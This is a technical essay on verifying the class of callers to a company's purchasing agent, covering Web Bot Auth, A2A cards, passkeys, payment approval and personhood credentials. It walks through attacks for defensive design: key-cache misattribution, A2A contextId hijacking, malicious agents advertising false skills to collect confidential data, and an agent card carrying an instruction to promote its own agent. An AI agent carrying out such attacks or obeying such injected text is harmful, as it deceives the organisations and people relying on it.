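Fetching the directory is also risky because an unknown caller chooses where the verifier connects. A hostile caller could name a server inside the purchasing company's network. The draft therefore advises verifiers to refuse private addresses and limit the size and duration of each fetch.

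The draft requires the signature to cover very little of the request. The caller must sign the `Signature-Agent` value and either the name of the receiving host or the full target address. Signing the method and path is optional. The caller can protect the body by adding a header that contains a hash of it and signing that header too, but the draft leaves this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages. In a call to the purchasing agent, the invoice number is in the body. If the caller signs only the `Signature-Agent` value and the host name, somebody who copies its three headers can attach them to a request with a different invoice number.

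### Why the verifier looks up the address and key together

A verifier that fetched a directory for every request would be slow, so it keeps copies of keys it has seen. The draft insists that it store each key with the address that published it, and look up the two as a pair. An attacker can exploit a verifier that searches by key alone:

1. The attacker publishes a key *K* at `mallory.example` and sends an ordinary signed request. The verifier fetches the directory and stores *K*.
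2. The attacker sends another request, signed with *K*, but with `supplier.example` in `Signature-Agent`.
3. The verifier finds *K* in its store, and the signature is valid. It records the request as the supplier's.

Signing the `Signature-Agent` value does not prevent this, because the attacker writes the false value before signing. The supplier can't prevent it either. The verifier never fetches the supplier's directory, so the supplier has no sign of the attack, and replacing its keys has no effect. If the verifier instead looks up the pair (`supplier.example`, *K*), it finds nothing, fetches the supplier's directory and does not find *K* there, so it must not attribute the request to the supplier.

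### What a valid signature proves

Once the verifier has matched a key to its address, a valid signature with that key proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the message. Meunier and Major state explicitly that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether the request is authorised. It also does not show that the message is new.

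Web standards reserve the key directory's fixed path, so keys published there can be attributed to the domain's operator. The draft also allows callers to publish keys at other paths, but on a shared host such a path might belong to any customer. To identify the company that is calling, a verifier should accept only keys from the fixed path.

The signature also does not establish that the caller is an AI agent, despite the word "bot" in the scheme's name. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a scripted program can use an authenticated agent identity without a language model taking part. A person at the supplier with access to the key could also sign a request by hand.

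An unsigned request is even less informative. It might seem reasonable to assume that agents sign and people don't, so that whoever sends no signature is probably a person. But in the survey of 30 agents, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. If no person's browser signs either, the likelihood ratio is:

P(unsigned | person) / P(unsigned | agent) = 1 / (29/30) ≈ 1.03

A missing signature therefore raises the odds that a person is calling by about 3%. The figure is rough because the survey counted products, not requests, and more agents may sign now. Even if nearly all agents signed, one trying to pass as a person could omit the headers, so the draft states that an unsigned request gives verifiers no information about whether the sender is automated, human or evading detection.

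### A day of exposure

The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. In its example directory, the server sets verifiers' cached copies to expire after 86,400 seconds, also one day. The two periods limit different kinds of damage.

Suppose the supplier's agent signs a request at 09:00 on Monday with a 24-hour lifetime, and someone copies it from a log. If the verifier does not check for repeats, the copied request works until 09:00 on Tuesday. Suppose instead that the thief takes the private key at 09:00 on Monday, and the supplier notices and removes the public key from its directory at 15:00. If the verifier keeps each copy of the directory for 24 hours and last refreshed it at 14:59, it will accept the stolen key until 14:59 on Tuesday, almost 30 hours after the theft.

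If the signature lifetime is *L*, the cache lifetime is *C* and the supplier removes the key *D* hours after the theft, a copied request works for at most the smaller of *L* and *D* + *C*, and a stolen key for *D* + *C*. With *D* at six hours:

| Signature lifetime | Key cache | Copied request works for up to | Stolen key works for up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 30 hours |
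| 5 minutes | 24 hours | 5 minutes | 30 hours |
| 5 minutes | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 7 hours |

Meunier and Major describe signature lifetimes as the only control that acts faster than removing a compromised key. This is true for signatures the agent has already made, but a thief with the key can keep making new ones, so the second row is no better than the first for a stolen key. The draft defines no way to revoke a key immediately. The period can also be longer than the table shows, since a verifier must not discard a stored key merely because the directory is unreachable.

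The purchasing agent's operator can set stricter rules than these defaults. The verifier can reject signatures with long lifetimes and refresh keys more often than the directory specifies. It can also respond to a weakly signed request by requiring a stronger signature, such as one that covers the body and includes a single-use number. For payments, these measures seem worth the extra traffic.

### What an Agent2Agent card adds

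A2A's agent cards describe agents that receive calls, but many of those agents also make calls, so the supplier's agent may have a card that the verifier could read. An A2A request does not include the caller's card or a reference to it, so the verifier must first establish the caller's domain another way, such as with Web Bot Auth, and then fetch the card from that domain.

Before signing a card, the publisher puts it into a canonical form, with a fixed field order and spacing, so that every copy of the same card gives the same bytes. The publisher then signs those bytes. According to *Card Signing*, a documentation page for the agent framework AG2, someone who alters an unsigned card could send calls to another host or remove a login requirement. Signing and checking cards are separate options in AG2, and developers have to turn on each one.

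The signature can include a field called `jku`, which gives the address of the signer's keys. Fetching keys from that address without checking it provides very little protection, because an attacker who substitutes a false card can sign it with their own key and put that key's address in `jku`. The signature check will then succeed. The verifier needs to get the key, or at least the address, from a source it already trusts.

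Even a validly signed card contains only its publisher's account of the agent. In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for attacks that remain possible when every party follows the A2A specification and uses all its optional protections. They had language models convert the specification into a formal model with 37 states and 76 transitions, then search the model for attacks. Manual review confirmed 11 of the 16 candidate attacks, rejected four and found one duplicate.

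One of the 11 involves skills, the entries in a card that describe what an agent can do. The publisher writes the text of each skill, such as its name, description and tags, and A2A has no way to check it. In the attack, a malicious agent advertises a skill in a sensitive field. A client picks the agent for that skill and sends it confidential data, and the agent returns invented results. Both follow A2A's rules throughout. A card that describes its owner as a supervised human assistant would be just as hard to check.

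Another attack threatens the purchasing agent more directly, because the caller is the attacker. A2A lets a client continue a conversation by sending its `contextId`, but the specification does not tie that identifier to the client that began the conversation. Any authenticated client that learns the identifier can add a task to another client's conversation and get answers based on its history. An outside agent could join a conversation in which an employee had discussed approving invoice 4471. The verifier would class the outside agent correctly, but its message would still reach the model alongside the employee's. Lotfi and colleagues propose that the server record who created each context and reject everyone else, unless the owner has agreed to share it. An operator can do this without waiting for the specification to change.

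One proposal for verifying skills is third-party attestation. An attester would sign a statement linking a particular skill to an agent's identity and key for a limited period. Before delegating a sensitive task, verifiers would check the statement using the attester's key from their own configuration, never from a `jku` in the card. Adding this step blocked the attack in a machine-checked model of the protocol. However, the model assumes the attester is honest, and the attestation does not cover the agent's behaviour at runtime. To use the idea for callers, an attester would have to vouch for the class as well as the skills, and A2A has no field for that.

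Public cards are also rare. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. The probe would have missed cards that companies share privately, but a verifier can't infer anything from a caller's lack of a public card.

Two reviewers judged 282 of the 310 cards benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card contained an instruction to make its own agent the top recommendation for certain tasks. GPT-5.5 judged the same cards and flagged 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious ones and 14 of the benign ones. Such screening can detect manipulative wording, but it would not detect a false statement of class that is plainly worded. A verifier that fetches a caller's card should keep the text away from the purchasing agent's model, which might follow instructions in it.

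### Registries and verifiable credentials

If callers can't credibly state their own class, someone else has to link their key to a class, which a registry does with a list. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a simple format in which each line is the address of a caller's keys or of a card that describes the caller. The October 2026 text is an individual proposal by employees of Cloudflare and Amazon, and the working group has not adopted it.

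This card is separate from A2A's. Its `trigger` field is `fetcher` if a user initiates the agent's requests and `crawler` if the agent scans on its own. The field is close to a source class, but the agent's operator writes it, so even in a signed card it is as self-declared as an unchecked `client_profile`.

Anyone can host a registry, for example as a file in a public code repository. An entry proves only that the maintainer included it, so its value depends on what the maintainer checked. If a trade association inspected its members' purchasing systems and listed only those, an entry would give a verifier evidence of the caller's class. That file could look identical to one that accepts every submission and so provides no such evidence.

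*Proof-of-Agentness* mentions two Cloudflare programmes of this kind: Verified bots, for registered bots and agents, and Signed agents, for those whose traffic carries signatures. Cloudflare is well placed to run them. According to figures that Fayolle and colleagues cite, 22.7% of websites used its services in May 2026, so bot operators have a strong reason to register. Cloudflare also sells tools for blocking bots, and its employees helped write both Web Bot Auth drafts. It has an interest in keeping its lists accurate, because its customers would notice bad ones, but also in becoming the gatekeeper that agents have to satisfy. Ghumare notes that A2A has no standard registry, so each operator has to build or buy a catalogue.

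With verifiable credentials, the caller presents the evidence of its class. An issuer signs statements about the caller, for example that it is an automated purchasing system belonging to a certain company, and ties them to the caller's key, so the caller must prove it holds that key to use the credential. The verifier doesn't need to contact the issuer during the call, but it needs a trust list of the issuers it accepts and what each may vouch for. A credential can also name the person behind an agent, though that person's identity would not establish the agent's class.

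Biometric Update reports that a September 2026 white paper from the identity company Indicio recommends this combination for agents that have not interacted before. Indicio, which sells software for issuing and checking such credentials, has shown an AI agent verifying a person's credential, but it still only plans mutual authentication between two agents. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin have built a prototype in which agents establish trust across organisations using credentials that state their roles and capabilities. The prototype shows that the format can express a caller's class, but finding an issuer who will check that class is harder.

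Several companies want to be that issuer. NewCore has raised $66 million for agent identity in businesses, Skyfire sells identity and payment credentials for agents, and Visa and Mastercard run their own schemes for agents that pay. Their incentives differ from the verifier's. An issuer that charges applicants loses money whenever it turns one away, while whoever relied on the credential bears the loss if the class is wrong. A payment company will care whether somebody pays, but may care little whether a script or a language model placed the order. Before adding an issuer to its trust list, the purchasing company should find out what the issuer checks before assigning a class, and what it owes if the class is wrong.

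### Invoice 4471 from another company's agent

In case (c), the purchasing company can avoid most of these difficulties because it already knows its suppliers. When it took on this supplier, someone in accounts copied the domain `supplier.example` from the contract into the supplier's record. The verifier accepts a Web Bot Auth signature from a recorded domain if the signature uses the fixed path, covers the request's method, path and body, expires within five minutes and includes a single-use number.

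The agent's request arrives with such a signature. The verifier fetches the supplier's directory, finds the key, checks the signature and matches the domain to the record. These checks show that someone with access to the supplier's key signed this exact text for the purchasing agent within the last few minutes. The verifier ignores `caller_type: human` and assigns the class "outside organisation". The purchasing agent can accept an invoice from this caller but not an order to pay one, so it refuses the request.

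The operator has good reason to call the class "outside organisation" instead of "outside agent". The operator can't tell from the signature whether the caller is the supplier's AI agent, a script or an employee, and the payment rule is the same for all three.

The verifier gives the same refusal to a caller that sends no signature and a caller whose signature fails verification. It treats every caller as an outsider unless a credential from the company's own platform or login server shows otherwise, so an outside agent gains nothing by hiding what it is. The signature helps determine what an outsider may do, such as submit an invoice in a supplier's name. The purchasing agent can hold an unsigned invoice for an employee to check.

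Two kinds of fraud would still get past the signature check. A thief can register `suppller.example`, publish a key there and sign requests correctly, and only comparing the domain with the supplier's record will reveal the misspelling. An intruder who controls the supplier's real system can send an invoice with new bank details that passes every check. Before the purchasing agent uses the new details, an employee should confirm them by calling the supplier on a number the company already had.

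## Establishing that a person is present

In case (d), the employee's browser agent submits the request through her logged-in session. If the purchasing agent then asks about the supplier's new bank details, software may answer. The operator therefore has to decide what it needs to know, because "human caller" can mean at least four things:

- Ownership: the account belongs to a person.
- Presence: a person is operating the device now.
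- Approval: a person has agreed to this exact request.
- Distinctness: a real person stands behind the caller, and the verifier has not already counted that person under another name.

Whether a person is present, whether that person owns the account, whether a person approved the action, and whether each account belongs to a different person are separate questions. If a colleague uses an employee's unlocked laptop, a person is present but doesn't own the account. The employee can use her phone to approve a payment that software submitted. Someone who runs fifty agents may own all fifty accounts but is only one person.

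Existing systems support some of these claims much better than others. In November 2026, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank assessed what governments can check before they let an agent act. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports that she rated authentication of the person who approves an action as strong and establishing whom the agent acts for as partial. She described confirming that a specific action falls within the agent's authority as still "to be built".

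### What a passkey login proves

A password login is evidence of who owns the account, provided the company's directory is right that the account belongs to an employee rather than an agent (Entra allows both). It is poor evidence that a person is present, because a program can store the password and enter it.

Passkeys provide some evidence of presence. A passkey is a key pair for one website, made under the WebAuthn standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). The private key stays with an authenticator, which may be a security chip in a phone, a USB key or a password manager. A login has five steps:

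1. The website sends a random challenge.
2. The browser puts the challenge and the website's address into a short record called the client data.
3. The authenticator asks the user for a gesture, such as a touch or a fingerprint. It then writes its authenticator data, which include a hash of the website's domain and one byte of flags.
4. The authenticator computes *s* = Sign(private key, authenticator data ‖ H(client data)).
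5. The website checks *s* with the public key it stored at registration, then checks the challenge, the address and the flags.

Two of the flags concern the user. Bit 0, user presence (UP), is 1 if someone interacted with the authenticator, usually by touching it. Bit 2, user verification (UV), is 1 if the authenticator also checked a PIN, fingerprint or face. The fingerprint never leaves the device. A byte ending in 101 means that the user was both present and verified, and one ending in 001 means only that someone was present.

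User presence (UP) does not show who touched the device. User verification (UV) is stronger, but several people may have registered fingerprints on one phone, and anyone who knows a PIN can use it. Under the WebAuthn standard, the "same user" may be more than one person.

Both flags are also statements by the authenticator. The signature prevents anyone from changing them later, but the authenticator could have set them falsely. Browser developers provide virtual authenticators for testing websites, and these can report both gestures with nobody there. When a user registers a passkey, the website can ask for an attestation, which is a signed statement of the authenticator's make and model. Passkeys that sync between devices often have no attestation, so a company that relies on UV for payments would do better to issue security keys of a known model and accept only those.

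### The session after the login

Suppose the employee logs in to the purchasing agent's web page with a passkey at 17:30. The website checks both flags and gives her browser a session cookie that lasts twelve hours. She tells her browser agent to deal with her inbox and goes home. At 21:00 the browser agent finds the supplier's email, opens the purchasing agent's page, types `pay invoice 4471, caller_type: human` and clicks the button.

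Suppose a model operates an employee's logged-in browser at 21:00. The session is valid and the cookie is genuine. Her browser could have sent the same cookie and the same request if she had typed and clicked herself, so any check that uses only the credential and the request must give the same answer in both cases. A stricter check of this kind doesn't help, and neither does proof of possession, because the browser would sign either request with the same key. The verifier may find hints about who operated the browser elsewhere, for instance in the timing of the clicks or in tests that try to detect a model by its abilities, but these don't check the credential.

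A stronger login doesn't remove the problem either. Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay* describes how the password manager 1Password works with Anthropic's Claude. When Claude reaches a login page, 1Password shows the user which credential Claude is requesting and why. The user approves with a biometric check, and 1Password fills in the credential without revealing it to the model. A person has therefore approved the login, but Claude makes the clicks that follow, until the task is complete and 1Password ends its access.

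Large companies already have this problem with their customers' agents. Biometric Update's *Indicio* describes a hypothetical case in which a household assistant uses a traveller's own login to redeem 120,000 of her air miles without permission. The airline can confirm only that someone redeemed the miles. United Airlines said on 11 November 2026 that it would block unauthorised third-party agents after seeing unintended purchases and account changes. It has to detect agents for this policy to work. Delta lets agents book through customers' accounts and holds the customers responsible, so its policy works even if it can't tell agents from people.

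Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves with text in their HTTP requests. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals*, Meta's shopping agent Muse sends no such text, and Amazon has blocked it from buying. Srinivasan (2026), in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web’s Rules of Engagement*, reports Amazon's similar complaint that Perplexity's Comet browser identifies itself as ordinary Chrome. Although the text is a self-declared label, a caller that admits to being an agent is probably telling the truth, since the admission usually brings stricter treatment.

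An honest browser agent could have its own credentials. 1Password proposes that a trusted application on the user's computer hold a key in the security chip and register it with the login server. That application would attest to the agent, because an agent's process cannot attest to itself. In case (d), the verifier would see that an agent was calling on the employee's behalf. This works only if the agent cooperates, because an uncooperative agent could still use her cookie.

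### Asking her to approve invoice 4471

The purchasing agent could instead ask the employee to approve the payment on her phone:

1. The verifier holds the payment. It sends her phone the supplier's name, account number, amount and invoice number, with a fresh random number *n*.
2. An app on the phone displays these details on a screen that the browser agent does not control.
3. She reads them and approves with her fingerprint, and the phone signs H(details ‖ *n*).
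4. The verifier recomputes the hash from the payment it is about to make and checks the signature.

If anything changes the account number after she approves, the hashes will not match. European payment law similarly requires the authentication code for an online payment to be specific to the amount and the payee. With the W3C's Secure Payment Confirmation, the browser displays the payee and amount in its own dialog and includes them in the signed data.

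The separate screen matters because an ordinary passkey prompt usually shows little more than the website's name. The invoice details appear on the web page, and software that controls the page could display invoice 4417 while the challenge covers 4471. An early version of WebAuthn included an extension to display transaction text on the authenticator, but browsers did not adopt it and the W3C removed it. Recent proposals also separate approval from the agent. User-mediated delivery, a draft submitted to the IETF, moves the decision to a context the user trusts, outside the agent's environment. *AAuth-Headers* (2026), another IETF draft, defines responses indicating that a user must act or that approval is pending, so the browser agent would know to wait.

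The signed approval is evidence that the employee approved the payment and was present at that moment, but it doesn't change the caller's class. Her fingerprint gives the same result whether she or her browser agent submitted the request, so the verifier still can't tell which of them did. It should record that the request came through the employee's session, possibly from software, and attach the approval separately. The operator can accept that uncertainty for this payment because it needed a human only to decide about the invoice. But the purchasing agent must also send its question about the bank details to her phone, because the browser agent may answer if the question appears on the web page.

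A signature also doesn't show that the employee was right to approve the payment. Proof's *The Five Levels of Verified Identity For the Agent Economy* claims that signed transactions will end authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending them money. Proof sells identity verification, and the claim goes too far, because victims of this fraud approve the payments themselves. If a forged invoice deceives the employee, her signature will mainly help establish afterwards who approved the payment.

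The biometrics company iProov has released an open-source alternative, the Human Approval and Presence Specification. According to Biometric Update, it draws on evidence that an agent does not have, such as a live face. A face check could replace or supplement the fingerprint, but the verifier would then depend on the check to reject fakes. Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity, which sells a competing product, argues that people are defeating such checks, sometimes within a year of their introduction.

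### Consent fatigue

Waiting for approval may delay the payment until morning if the request arrives at 21:00. Prompts also take the employee's attention, and Ryan Galluzzo of NIST has warned about "consent exhaustion". According to Biometric Update, an Indicio executive cited a survey that found about 71 agents working for each employee. If each agent asked for one approval in an eight-hour day, she would get a prompt roughly every seven minutes and would probably soon approve them without reading them.

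Attackers can exploit this habit. In 2022 an intruder got into Uber's systems after repeated login attempts sent a contractor a series of approval requests and the contractor accepted one. Displaying the transaction helps only if the person reads it. The operator should therefore save prompts for payments where a mistake would be expensive, such as those to a new payee or for a large amount. Invoice 4471 warrants a prompt because the supplier's bank details changed last week.

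The employee could also sign a mandate in advance. Proof describes one that states its scope, maximum amount, duration and the kind of counterparty allowed. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposed that users give agents a similar credential stating the agent's identity and permissions. In another draft submitted to the IETF, the user signs the limits, the time window and a hash of the operator's instructions with their key, and the signed record goes into an append-only log before the agent starts. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, began work in April on standards for payments by agents, with contributions from Google and Mastercard.

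A mandate reduces the number of prompts but is weaker evidence of approval. If the employee had approved a mandate to pay known suppliers up to $5,000 each this week, it would cover invoice 4471 even if she had never heard of that invoice. The operator could exclude payments to changed accounts from every mandate, so that paying invoice 4471 would still require a prompt.

### Counting people without naming them

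None of these methods shows how many people control a group of callers, which matters most to services open to the public. Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility* quotes the identity project World as saying that a few individuals used large numbers of agents to promote particular crypto tokens on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

In August 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed personhood credentials for this problem. An issuer would check that someone was a real person and give each person at most one credential. The holder could then use services under pseudonyms that nobody could link, even if the services and the issuer worked together. If *k* is a secret in the holder's credential, one way to do this is to compute a pseudonym for each service:

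*p* = *F*(*k*, service)

Here *F* is a function whose outputs look random to anyone without *k*. The holder also supplies a zero-knowledge proof that *p* comes from a valid credential, without revealing which one. A person always has the same *p* at a given service, so they cannot claim a second free trial there. Their *p* at any other service is unrelated.

World ID, which predates the proposal, is the best-known credential of this kind. A device called the Orb scans a person's irises and checks that the person has not registered before. According to Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*, Sada says World ID has more than 40 million users, nearly 20 million of them verified in person. Because many users have not verified in person, a service that needs each user to be a distinct person should specify which kind of World ID it accepts.

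World's AgentKit, which it launched in beta in March 2026 and later opened to individuals, extends World ID to agents. Documentation from Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for agents, and a description by AgentLair (2026), an email service for agents, give the steps:

1. A person verifies once with the Orb.
2. The person registers the address of a cryptocurrency wallet, in effect a public key, in a public blockchain record called AgentBook.
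3. The agent signs its request with the wallet's private key and puts the proof in a header.
4. The service checks the signature, looks up the wallet in AgentBook and finds an anonymous identifier for the person.

AgentLair gives agents with a registered person three free emails, then charges $0.01 per email. The check suits this purpose because it limits free use per person instead of per agent.

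The result shows that something with access to the wallet's key signed the request, and that a person who had once visited an Orb registered that wallet. Browserbase summarises this as "a real human is behind this agent", but it is evidence only of distinctness, not of presence or approval. A nightly script with the key would pass while its owner slept. If the purchasing agent took AgentKit as proof of a human caller, the employee's browser agent could pass in case (d), while the employee herself, typing without a wallet, would fail.

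### Requesting proof with x401

Proof's *x401* is a protocol that lets a service specify what evidence it needs about a person. When the caller, which x401 calls the agent, requests a protected address, the service replies with a `PROOF-REQUEST` header that describes the required credential and contains a fresh random number. The caller passes this request unchanged to the person's wallet, an app that holds identity credentials. The person authorises the wallet to respond, and the caller retries with the response in a `PROOF-RESPONSE` header. If the caller can't open a wallet, it can give the person a link to a page that opens one.

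The credential determines what the answer proves. A personhood credential could establish distinctness, while one from a bank could establish that its holder is a customer. The exchange also gives some evidence that a person is present if the wallet requires a fingerprint each time.

The basic x401 exchange does not prove that the person approved a specific request. An x401 requirement covers a route, such as the address for submitting payments, and the protocol does not tie the answer to the request's contents. A caller could obtain an answer for invoice 4471 and send it with invoice 4417. OpenID4VP, the standard x401 uses for the wallet's request, has an optional field for transaction details, but x401's examples don't use it. Proof sells transaction signing as a separate part of its platform, according to Help Net Security's *Proof’s x401 establishes an open protocol for AI agent identity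 and authorization*.

Version 0.2.0 also doesn't require the answer to be linked to a particular agent. The service writes the wallet request, whereas in an earlier version the agent wrote it and identified itself in it. Once the person has answered, the service can issue a bearer token, which lasts 300 seconds in x401's example, so the person doesn't have to answer every time.

Help Net Security's launch report describes x401 as combining identity and authorisation into a single proof that lets agents act for people. But the specification lists as an open question how a person could delegate fully enough that an agent would not need human interaction for each request.

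### Trusted Agent Delegation

The framework in Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) starts from the website's side. Cloudflare developed it with Tools for Humanity, the company behind World ID. Biometric Update recounts its example of Ezra, a personal assistant with four clients. If a bank sees one client guessing passwords through Ezra, it can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three. The framework would let websites require one of four levels of user identification:

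- Nothing: the site can judge only the agent.
- Session: the site can connect the requests in one session and act against that session alone.
- Account: an identifier from the agent's operator or a third party stays the same across sessions.
- Unique: a third-party identifier, such as a government ID or a World ID, stays the same everywhere.

If an assistant's operator reported honestly, the purchasing agent could learn from the account level that the same user of that assistant had returned. The unique level supports distinctness. Neither level shows that the user is present or has approved a payment. An identifier that lasts for years is weaker evidence of presence than a CAPTCHA, which the partners criticise for proving only that a human was there at one moment.

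Rijo (2026) notes in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that the framework focuses on agents hosted away from the user's device, so an agent in the employee's own browser, as in case (d), is outside its main scope. The partners are still forming a working group and have given no timetable, and both have products that would benefit.

| Evidence | Ownership | Presence | Approval of this exact request | Distinctness |
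|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password login | Yes, if the directory is right | No | No | No |
| Passkey login with UV | Yes, if the directory is right | At login | No | No |
| Payment details signed on her phone | Yes, if the phone is registered to her | At approval | Yes | No |
| AgentKit | No | No | No | Yes |
| x401 | Depends on the credential | If the wallet checks each time | Only with added transaction details | Depends on the credential |
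| Trusted Agent Delegation, account level | Only of an account with the agent's operator or a third party | No | No | No |
| Trusted Agent Delegation, unique level | No | No | No | Yes, if the issuer allows one identifier per person |

### Lending, selling and tracking

All of this evidence depends on an issuer. A personhood issuer, for instance, must reject applications for invented people and repeat applications from the same person. The verifier must also trust the device to protect its keys, display the right transaction and report user gestures accurately.

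Cryptography does little to stop a willing holder from lending or selling a credential. The employee could give a colleague her PIN, and some password managers let people share passkeys. Someone could verify with an Orb and sell the use of a registered wallet. Repeating the biometric check would make this harder, but the seller could agree to take part each time. A personhood credential therefore raises the price of each additional "person" but can't rule out fakes. A rented identity would save only $0.03 in email charges at AgentLair, but one that worked at hundreds of services, or in a vote, could be worth much more.

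Privacy advocates object that proof of personhood could become a way to track people. World replies that its zero-knowledge proofs let a service learn that a verified person authorised an agent without learning who. This hides the person's name but may not prevent tracking, because if an agent uses the same wallet everywhere, services can compare their records and follow it from site to site. The unique level of Trusted Agent Delegation has the same problem, since its identifier stays the same everywhere, unlike the 2024 proposal's pseudonyms, which services cannot link.

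A separate objection to biometric enrolment is that people can't replace their irises after a leak. World says it stores the resulting data in encrypted pieces across a network of computers. Spain's data protection authority nevertheless ordered the project to stop collecting such data there in March 2024.

Mozilla (2026) objects to schemes that rely on hardware that manufacturers control, because people might then have to buy expensive devices from a few companies to use the web. It argues that bots do harm by operating beyond human scale, so sites can limit that harm without knowing who anyone is. It is developing Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) with Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. Sites that already have good evidence that someone is a person would issue anonymous tokens, which that person's browser could present to other sites. PACT seems to be a good option for websites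 that want to limit traffic. But according to TechSpot, a token shows either that a human is involved or that an agent is acting for one, so it could not distinguish case (a) from case (d).

The purchasing agent's operator can avoid most of these objections because it only needs to verify an employee the company already knows, rather than count anonymous strangers. A security key and an approval screen on a company phone would provide enough evidence for invoice 4471, without an iris scan or an identifier that other websites can see.

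## Testing the class by what the caller can do

Every credential described so far depends on an issuer that knew the caller's class, or should have known it. A verifier can instead give the caller a task that only one class can do, or watch how the caller behaves. This could work with a stranger, because nobody has to vouch for the caller.

The best-known test of this kind is the CAPTCHA, which asks a website's visitors to do something that programs find hard, such as reading distorted text. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) describes how image-recognition networks became better than people at the text puzzles and how later models narrowed the remaining gaps between programs and people. It concludes that current CAPTCHAs fail to distinguish a person from an agent that can plan its way through a page.

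Services built for agents, by contrast, aim to keep out people and simple scripts. Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, makes its users solve a CAPTCHA before posting. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) reports that people could get past it by hand or with a language model, then post through the site's API. Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz said there was no way to verify whether a post came from an agent or a person posing as one (Fortune, 2026).

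### Three reading tests against the clock

In *ACAPTCHA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a harder test for the same purpose. They score a caller on three abilities: action (such as sending HTTP requests), reasoning, and memory from one round to the next. Each ability scores 1 if the caller can use it within a time limit τ, and 0 otherwise. An agent scores ⟨1, 1, 1⟩, a human scores ⟨0, 0, 0⟩, and a script scores any other combination.

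People have all three abilities, of course. They score 0 because they can't use them fast enough, so the line between people and agents depends entirely on choosing τ well above an agent's time and well below a person's. The test has three rounds:

1. The verifier sends a dense technical report, 682 tokens long on average, with a question that has a short answer. The report scatters the relevant facts and includes misleading early conclusions, to defeat keyword searches.
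2. A second report refers to the first only indirectly, so the caller needs to remember what it read.
3. A third report draws on both.

The caller has 15 seconds per round, after an allowance for network delay, and one wrong or late answer ends the session.

Xu and colleagues ran 20 sessions with Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.6. The median answer took 7.1 seconds, and in 18 sessions (90%) no answer took longer than 15 seconds, whether or not it was correct. The sessions totaled 47 rounds. Each had at least one round, so if *b* sessions reached the third round, then 20 + 2*b* ≤ 47, and *b* is at most 13. The agent therefore failed at least seven of the 20 sessions. Newer models would probably do better.

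No people took the test. Xu and colleagues estimate a person's minimum time per round from published figures for reading, deciding and typing:

682/5 + 0.35 + 10/0.9 ≈ 148 seconds

This assumes the person reads the whole report. Someone who read the question first and skimmed for the answer could be quicker, but finding the answer three times in under 15 seconds each, without help, seems very unlikely.

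The evidence that the test excludes scripts is weaker, since Xu and colleagues did not test any. They exclude scripts by definition, because they treat any program that passes as having all three abilities and therefore as an agent. Their security proof is similarly limited, since it concludes that callers lacking one or more of these abilities rarely pass by assuming that they rarely solve the challenge.

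### Evidence that a model took part

*Proof-of-Agentness*, a later paper by Xu and Li, makes a narrower claim. It seeks evidence of "language model participation", meaning that the caller used a model's output to interpret information, choose an action or produce a response. The aim is to protect services for agents from scripts that send junk at almost no cost, by requiring callers to bear the cost of running a model.

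The verifier fills a private template with random facts to make a report of roughly 600 to 1,100 words, then asks a question about those facts, such as which of two receptors had the higher value in a laboratory test. Because it chose the facts, it can compute the answer without a model. Eight models answered 96.5% of 800 questions correctly, with scores ranging from 85% to 100%. A script that looked for text near the question's keywords got 21% right, and one that extracted facts with fixed patterns got 4%.

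Callers used an average of 1,647 tokens per answer, and the models' median times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds. The server took about a third of a millisecond to create a challenge and check the answer. Some honest agents will fail for unrelated reasons. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, failed two questions about food safety because of its safety filters.

The two scripts were a weak test. The library held 40 templates and 291 questions, and the paper warns that somebody who collected enough challenges could reconstruct the library and answer by fixed rules. A good coding agent could probably write a script that does this and passes without using a model, so better models may narrow the gap between agents and scripts.

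The paper also proposes a combined score that gives a caller the full 100 points for either passing a challenge or presenting a verified declaration that it is an agent. A script can also hold a signed agent identity, so a service that needs evidence that a model is behind the caller should keep the two results separate.

### Watching the caller

A verifier can also classify callers without setting them a task. *Proof-of-Agentness* recorded 720 visits to a test shop by twelve people and several bots and agents. Four classifiers used features such as clicks, scrolling and pauses, and averaged 95.8% accuracy on shopping tasks they had not trained on. None misclassified a person, but one labelled 46 of the 360 bot visits as agents and another labelled 47. The most accurate classifier made no mistakes, but the same bot and agent programs appeared in training and testing, so this is weak evidence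 of how well it would classify a program it has never seen.

Wang (2026) found in *FP-Agent* that typing, scrolling and mouse movements separated seven browsing agents from people. The method detected all seven, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught one. Cloudflare has since launched Precursor, which tracks pointer movements and typing rhythm throughout a session. Elmore and Wolters say in *Introducing Precursor* that bots can look human in short bursts but that this is hard to sustain. They work for Cloudflare and give no error rates.

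This evidence could help in case (d), where the verifier can't use the credential to distinguish the employee from her browser agent. Unnaturally smooth pointer movements would be a good reason to ask for approval on her phone. The verifier can't use pointer movements in cases (b), (c) and (e), where the caller has no pointer.

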